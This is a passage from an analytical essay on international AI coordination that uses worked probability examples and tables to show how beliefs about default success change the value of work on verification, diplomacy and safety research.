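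Most likely, the two governments were already looking for things to agree on, Mythos made AI one of them, and the summer's incidents turned their attention to accidents. If so, the channel came about mostly by default. But Bessent has said only that the US proposed it, not where American officials got the idea, and ideas from unofficial meetings can reach ministers without any public record. The channel is therefore weak evidence either way about how much people outside government can achieve by organising such meetings.

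## How the chance of a default solution changes the value of work

The value of work is the difference it makes to the expected outcome, which is roughly the stakes multiplied by the change in the chance of success. If Washington and Beijing would have set up their incident channel anyway, the people who argued for one achieved little by doing so, however useful the channel proves. A high chance of either success or failure by default can therefore make work less valuable.

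Suppose an uncontrolled race carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and good coordination would cut this to 5 per cent. Making coordination one percentage point more likely then reduces the chance of catastrophe by 0.15 points. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that saves 12 million lives in expectation. A number this large makes almost any work look worthwhile, so it doesn't help much in choosing between kinds of work. That choice depends more on how much each kind changes the chance that coordination succeeds.

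### When extra work tips the balance

Suppose a programme of work would raise the odds of coordination (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 22 per cent. If the chance of success starts at 50 per cent, the odds rise from 1 to 1.22 and the chance rises to 55 per cent. A starting chance of 5 per cent would rise only to 6 per cent, and one of 95 per cent to just under 96. The same work therefore adds about five times as much to the chance of success when that chance starts at 50 per cent as when it starts at 5 or 95 per cent.

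On a graph, this relationship is a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. The horizontal axis is the natural logarithm of the odds, the vertical axis is the chance of success, P, and the slope is P(1 − P). The slope is 0.25 at even odds but only 0.0475 when P is 5 or 95 per cent. Starting from even odds, a 22 per cent improvement in the odds is a move of 0.2 along the horizontal axis, which raises the chance of success by about 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 percentage points.

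The image comes from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One of its characters thinks a careless project is so unlikely to succeed that small improvements to it aren't worth her time. An optimist about coordination could decide against small improvements for the opposite reason, that success is already so likely.

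The curve for AI coordination may not be exactly logistic, but some kind of S-shaped curve is plausible. Nobody knows how much work coordination needs. Extra work turns failure into success only if the amount needed is slightly more than people would have done anyway, and someone who is nearly certain of success or failure must think this unlikely.

### Hopeless, in the balance or solved anyway

Two people may both put the chance of a default solution at 50 per cent, one because they think the outcome is finely balanced, and the other because they are fairly sure that coordination is either hopeless or inevitable but have no idea which. The second person should expect much less from extra work.

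Suppose there are three possible worlds. In the first, coordination fails whatever anyone does; in the second, it has an even chance of happening by default; and in the third, it happens anyway. The programme raises the chance of coordination by 5 percentage points in the second world and has no effect in the others. Table 12 shows how the programme's value depends on the probability someone assigns to each world.

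**Table 12. What a programme adds under different beliefs**

| Hopeless | In the balance | Solved anyway | Chance of a default solution | Gain from the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 1 point |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 1 point |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 70% | 1 point |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 50% | 3 points |

Shifting credence from "hopeless" to "solved anyway" raises the chance of a default solution from 30 to 70 per cent but doesn't change the programme's value. That value triples when credence shifts to the balanced world, even though the chance of a default solution stays the same.

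Much of the dispute between pessimists and optimists therefore matters little to the decision to join such a programme. Someone who stops believing Aschenbrenner and starts believing that self-interest will prevent a race has changed her forecast completely, but she still thinks that extra work is pointless. She should care more about how often work has been decisive. The history of arms control is useful here, because campaigners and scientists seem to have mattered more to the test ban than to the hotline. The race experiments are less useful, because they are a reason to put less credence in "solved anyway" but don't show whether that credence should move to "hopeless" or "in the balance".

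The real possibilities don't divide neatly into three worlds. If the programme also added half a point in each of the outer worlds, someone with the beliefs in the first row would expect a gain of 1.4 points instead of 1. Most of that gain would still come from the balanced world.

### Multiplying by the chance of failure

A common shortcut for valuing work on a problem is to multiply the problem's importance by the chance that it won't be solved by default. By this rule, if the estimated chance of a default solution rises from 50 to 75 per cent, extra work is worth half as much.

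The rule is correct if extra work rescues a fixed share of the cases that would otherwise fail. For example, a backup system that works one time in ten when the main system fails adds 8 percentage points to the chance of success when the default chance is 20 per cent, and 2 points when it is 80 per cent. Paul Christiano made an estimate that fits this pattern in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He guessed that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10 per cent, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could cut that loss to 5 per cent.

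The shortcut also works if a person becomes more optimistic by lowering her credence in both of the other worlds by the same proportion. Suppose someone starts with the first row of Table 12 and then halves her credence in both "hopeless" and "in the balance", to 20 and 10 per cent. The chance of failure by default falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and the programme's gain falls from 1 point to half a point. But if she lowers only her credence in "hopeless", using the shortcut would lead her to value the work less when she has no reason to.

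The shortcut is least accurate for people who think failure is very likely. It implies that work on a problem with a 95 per cent chance of failure is nearly twice as valuable as work on one with a 50 per cent chance, whereas on the logistic curve it is about a fifth as valuable.

### The value of agreeing sooner

The programme in Table 12 achieves nothing if coordination will happen anyway, but people who can't change whether the world coordinates may still change when it does. If the hazard rate is 2 per cent a year and an agreement would end the danger, reaching it two years sooner averts about 4 percentage points of risk (1 − 0.98²).

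Reaching an agreement even slightly sooner can matter. Suppose the agreement removes only three quarters of the hazard, like the fall from 20 to 5 per cent in the opening example. Bringing it forward by three months then averts nearly 0.4 percentage points of risk. Someone who gives "solved anyway" a 40 per cent chance should count this as 0.15 points. The programme in the first row of Table 12 is worth exactly the same to her, because it makes coordination one point more likely. People who expect coordination by default can therefore still have good reasons to work on it, provided that the danger in the meantime is real and that they can speed up the agreement.

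In his essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt assumes that someone would eventually solve most research problems anyway, so extra money makes the solution come sooner. If the field spends *R* dollars in the year when the solution would have arrived, an extra dollar brings it forward by 1/*R* years. If the world spent $100 million a year on verification research, an extra $10 million would bring the finished equipment forward by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

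At a hazard of 2 per cent a year, finishing the equipment five weeks sooner would avert about 0.2 percentage points of risk, but only if the lack of equipment was delaying an agreement that would end the danger. If the equipment would have gone unused until governments wanted it, finishing it sooner achieves nothing. Anyone trying to hasten an agreement therefore needs to know what is delaying it.

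### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours divides the value of work on a problem into three factors in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. *Scale* is how much better the world would be if the problem were solved. *Solvability*, which others call tractability, is the share of the problem that doubling the effort on it would solve. *Neglectedness* depends on how much effort the problem already receives. If 500 people work on a problem and doubling their number would solve a tenth of it, one more person would solve about 0.02 per cent of it.

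A default solution can distort all three factors. Suppose governments are likely to solve half of the problem for their own reasons. Someone might halve the scale because less will remain to be done, halve the solvability because governments will have taken the easy steps, and halve the neglectedness because officials are working on it too. Her estimate of the work's value would then fall to an eighth because of a single fact. To avoid this, 80,000 Hours usually counts only people who are deliberately working on the problem, and lowers the solvability score if most of the useful effort comes from people with other motives.

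Neglectedness matters because the same amount of extra work usually achieves less in a larger field. Cotton-Barratt derives this for problems whose difficulty is almost completely unknown. If a problem might need ten units of work or ten thousand, he suggests treating every doubling of the total as equally likely to be the one that solves it. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the solution needs between one and 64 times the work done so far. That range contains six doublings, so each has a 10 per cent chance. If the work so far totals 100 person-years, another 100 would add 10 percentage points to the chance of a solution. Once the total reached 800, adding another 10 points would take 800 more, so each extra person-year would add an eighth as much.

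Cotton-Barratt applies a version of this model to nuclear fusion. He supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is an even chance of success before total spending reaches 100 times its present level. Under these assumptions, an extra dollar of research is worth about $22. He regards such figures as rough starting points. The model fails when part of the job is large and predictable, for example if a treaty required inspectors to fit meters in every big data centre. Fitting half of the meters might then provide much less than half of the benefit.

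Pessimists can overlook how much more one person's work adds when few others are working on a problem. Suppose that doubling the work on a problem doubles the odds of success. One more person then adds about P(1 − P)/*n* to the chance of success, where P is the current chance and *n* is the number of people already working on it. If 1,000 people are working on a problem with a 50 per cent chance of success, one more adds 0.025 percentage points. If ten people are working on a problem with a 5 per cent chance, one more adds nearly 0.5 percentage points, about 19 times as much. A low chance of success is a much better reason to give up when many people have tried than when hardly anyone has. This supports Katja Grace's complaint that people call coordination impossible without having tried it.

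### A more crowded field

Coordination on AI has become much less neglected since the middle of 2026. Company employees, chief executives, governments and economists have all taken it up. Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* mentions three companion papers of his own from the same year.

Crowding reduces the value of one more person, but the events that attracted the crowd may have made success more likely. Suppose that four times as many people now work on coordination and that its chance of success, P, has risen from 10 to 40 per cent. Crowding alone would cut the value of one more person to a quarter, but P(1 − P) has risen from 0.09 to 0.24, so one more person is worth about two thirds as much as before. If the chance had instead risen from 50 to 80 per cent, P(1 − P) would have fallen, and one more person would be worth about a sixth as much as before.

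The newcomers are also spread unevenly across the different kinds of work. Signing an open letter takes a few minutes, and another theoretical model of a race between laboratories probably adds less than it would have in 2025, but neither shows whether a hostile government could tamper with an inspector's equipment. Public demand for a slower pace could even make such equipment more valuable. If an agreement needs both willing governments and working equipment, making the equipment 10 percentage points more likely to be ready raises the chance of having both by 2 points when the chance of willing governments is 20 per cent, and by 6 points when it is 60 per cent.

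Cotton-Barratt assumes for simplicity that one person's contribution doesn't change what other people do. He acknowledges that this assumption can be wrong in either direction. Early work can attract others by showing that a problem is worth their time, or deter them by suggesting that someone is already handling it. If a researcher takes a job that an equally good candidate would have filled, the researcher adds only the value of what that candidate does instead. This matters more as a field attracts more good applicants.

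### Now or later

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the value of work can also depend greatly on when it is done. Someone who works on a distant danger may choose the wrong problem, or spend years on something that others would have done anyway. He calls this nearsightedness, and it is a reason to wait. But starting early is better for work that changes a movement's direction, improves people's skills or brings in more people, and for projects whose stages must follow one another. He guessed that specific research could be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much.

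Ord was writing when a survey of experts put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, which left at least 25 years to prepare. Recruiting is worth less relative to direct work if the deadline is near. Suppose someone can spend a year recruiting and training two people, after which all three work on verification. If the deadline is five years away, this produces 12 years of work by the deadline, compared with 5 from working alone from the start. If the deadline is 18 months away, both plans produce 1.5 years of work. If it is a year away, recruiting produces no work by then.

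Nobody knows which deadline is right. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that both individual plans and the whole portfolio of work should reflect this uncertainty, with some people preparing for powerful AI within a year or two and others for a much longer wait. Ord credits Cotton-Barratt with a point that suggests giving the early dates extra weight. If the danger comes early, fewer people will have worked on it, so each person's contribution will matter more.

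Verification equipment is a good candidate for early work because engineers must design it, try to break it and test it, one step after another, and ten times as many engineers could not finish in a tenth of the time. A campaign for a particular treaty clause can wait until diplomats are discussing treaties, when its organisers will know more about what to ask for.

### When work makes things worse

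Work on coordination can also backfire. A clumsy campaign might turn AI safety into a partisan cause, or a leaked proposal might convince a rival that the other side is trying to trap it. Any estimate of the work's value should therefore subtract the expected harm from such outcomes.

The harm may be greatest where coordination would have succeeded anyway, because there is most to lose there. Suppose the programme in Table 12 has a one in four chance of lowering the probability of coordination by 5 points in the world where it was already certain. For someone with credences of 40, 20 and 40 per cent, this reduces the expected gain by half a point, leaving a net gain of half a point. If she moves 20 points of credence from "hopeless" to "solved anyway", the net gain falls to a quarter of a point. If she moves 20 points the other way, it rises to three quarters of a point.

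A confident optimist should therefore be especially wary of noisy or irreversible interventions. A pessimist who thinks there is nothing to lose could also do real damage with them if coordination isn't hopeless.

### Time and safety research

Coordination and safety research can each make the other more useful. Rivals that agree to slow down gain time, but that time reduces the danger only if someone learns how to make AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to use as research tools. If developers replace each model twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to work with it. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would divert money from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

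But good enough safety research could also make a slowdown unnecessary. Table 13 shows both effects. Suppose developers must pass through a dangerous period. Without safety research, the cumulative hazard is 2, which means an 86 per cent chance of catastrophe (1 − *e*⁻²). Developers have one year to prepare in a race or three under an agreement, and safety research halves the hazard at regular intervals.

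**Table 13. How the value of an agreement depends on safety research**

| Halvings of the hazard per year | Risk with one year to prepare | Risk with three years | Points the agreement saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 86% | 0 |
| One half | 76% | 51% | 25 |
| 1 | 63% | 22% | 41 |
| 2 | 39% | 3% | 36 |
| 4 | 12% | Under 1% | 12 |

Improving safety research makes the agreement more valuable while the research is weak, but less valuable once it is strong. The two therefore start as complements and become substitutes. The table leaves out the danger from existing models during the extra years, which would make delay harmful if people learned nothing in that time.

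In Gan's main scenario, safety research and coordination are mostly substitutes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates that requiring racing laboratories to devote 25 per cent of their computing power to safety, instead of 5, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 per cent. A common rule on speed would lower it much more, from 75 to 6 per cent, and the extra safety research would then reduce it only to about 4 per cent.

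This depends on how much safety research achieves, which nobody knows, according to Gan (2026) in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. His estimate comes from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that measures equivalent to about a year's pause could reduce the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats 75 per cent as the top of a range and also considers a starting risk of 25 per cent. The same proportional cut in the hazard would then reduce the risk to about 10 per cent, a fall of 15 percentage points instead of 35.

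Weak safety research could also make an agreement impossible to keep. Gan considers a regulator that promises to hold the chance of catastrophe to around 1 per cent a month and to delay development by no more than a year. Without better safety methods, the hazard from the most advanced model in his scenario would be 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Even if a laboratory put all its computing power into safety research, this would take about 17 months at the estimated rate. The dangerous period lasts 18 months at full speed and up to 30 with the delay. If safety research were half as productive as he estimates, the regulator could not keep both promises, however the laboratory divided its computing power.

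Gan finds that a laboratory can come close to the best possible plan by doing safety research first and then developing at the usual speed. Computing power grows so quickly in his scenario that a laboratory starting a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to match the original rate of progress, which leaves the rest for safety. If safety research is only just productive enough for a version of this plan to keep both promises, the risk is 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. What safety researchers can achieve during a delay therefore partly determines whether diplomats can offer one short enough for governments to accept.

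The value of a short delay is also in dispute. If a second year of delay cut the hazard by the same proportion as the first, the risk would fall from 40 to about 17 per cent, so the first year would be worth more than the second. *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* suggests that each extra year may instead be worth more than the last, because AI poses many separate risks. Suppose a good outcome requires solving five problems, each with a 30 per cent chance of being solved. The chance of solving all five is 0.2 per cent. If a year's delay raises each chance to 60 per cent, the chance of solving all five rises to 8 per cent. If a second year raises each to 90 per cent, it rises to 59 per cent. Someone who believes this should care less about getting a brief pause and more about whether it can be extended.

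### Which work keeps its value

Table 14 compares three kinds of work under different beliefs about whether coordination will happen by default. The verification programme makes coordination 5 percentage points more likely in the balanced world. The diplomacy brings forward by three months an agreement that is already certain to happen. The safety research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk. That risk is 20 per cent without coordination and 5 per cent with it, or 12.5 per cent on average in the balanced world. The sizes of these effects are invented, so only the changes from row to row matter.

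**Table 14. Points of catastrophe risk that each kind of work averts**

| Hopeless, in the balance, solved anyway | Verification | Diplomacy | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 20%, 40% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.63 |

The value of safety research varies least because it helps whether or not rivals cooperate. Almost all of the value of verification comes from the balanced world. In the table, diplomacy is worth most when an agreement is coming anyway, but only because the table leaves out diplomacy that makes an agreement possible.

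If Aschenbrenner is right that rivals can't hold to an agreement, safety research is the obvious choice, particularly if it produces results quickly enough to use during a race. Verification work would have only side benefits, such as showing how buyers use exported chips. Diplomacy could still set up channels for communicating during incidents. Persuading leaders of the danger could help if it made them use more of their lead for safety, but it could speed up the race if it mainly convinced them that the winner would dominate.

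People who expect self-interest to restrain developers should care more about persuasion, because developers respond only to dangers they believe in. Public demonstrations of a model's dangerous behaviour are likely to be more useful than general warnings, since rivals can repeat the test. On this view, verifying that developers are holding back matters if each would do so only when the others did (a stag hunt), but not if each would do so regardless.

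If markets and regulators will solve most AI coordination problems, the most valuable work is giving them the information they lack. Auditors who can examine a model properly, reliable incident reports and safety tests that a law could require would all help them act sooner. International diplomacy matters less for ordinary accidents, but domestic regulators can't deal with a foreign rival that ignores them.

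Someone who expects AI itself to make coordination easy should focus on what the market will supply too late. One example is an AI inspector that two hostile countries could both trust, and building one is both safety research and verification research. Early diplomacy also remains valuable, because rivals will make some promises only before they know who is winning.

Verification and diplomacy are worth most to people who think coordination is possible but won't happen by default. Each depends on the other, because verification equipment is useless unless governments want it, and a government that wants an agreement may refuse to sign one it can't check. Persuasion can make governments willing, but it is the riskiest of the four kinds of work because the same evidence of danger could lead one government to negotiate and another to race harder.

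Someone who can't decide between these views could work on better tests for dangerous abilities. A laboratory in a race can use them to notice when it should stop, a regulator can require them, and the parties to a treaty need them to decide what to limit. The tests would also give leaders who doubt the danger more reliable evidence than a forecast.
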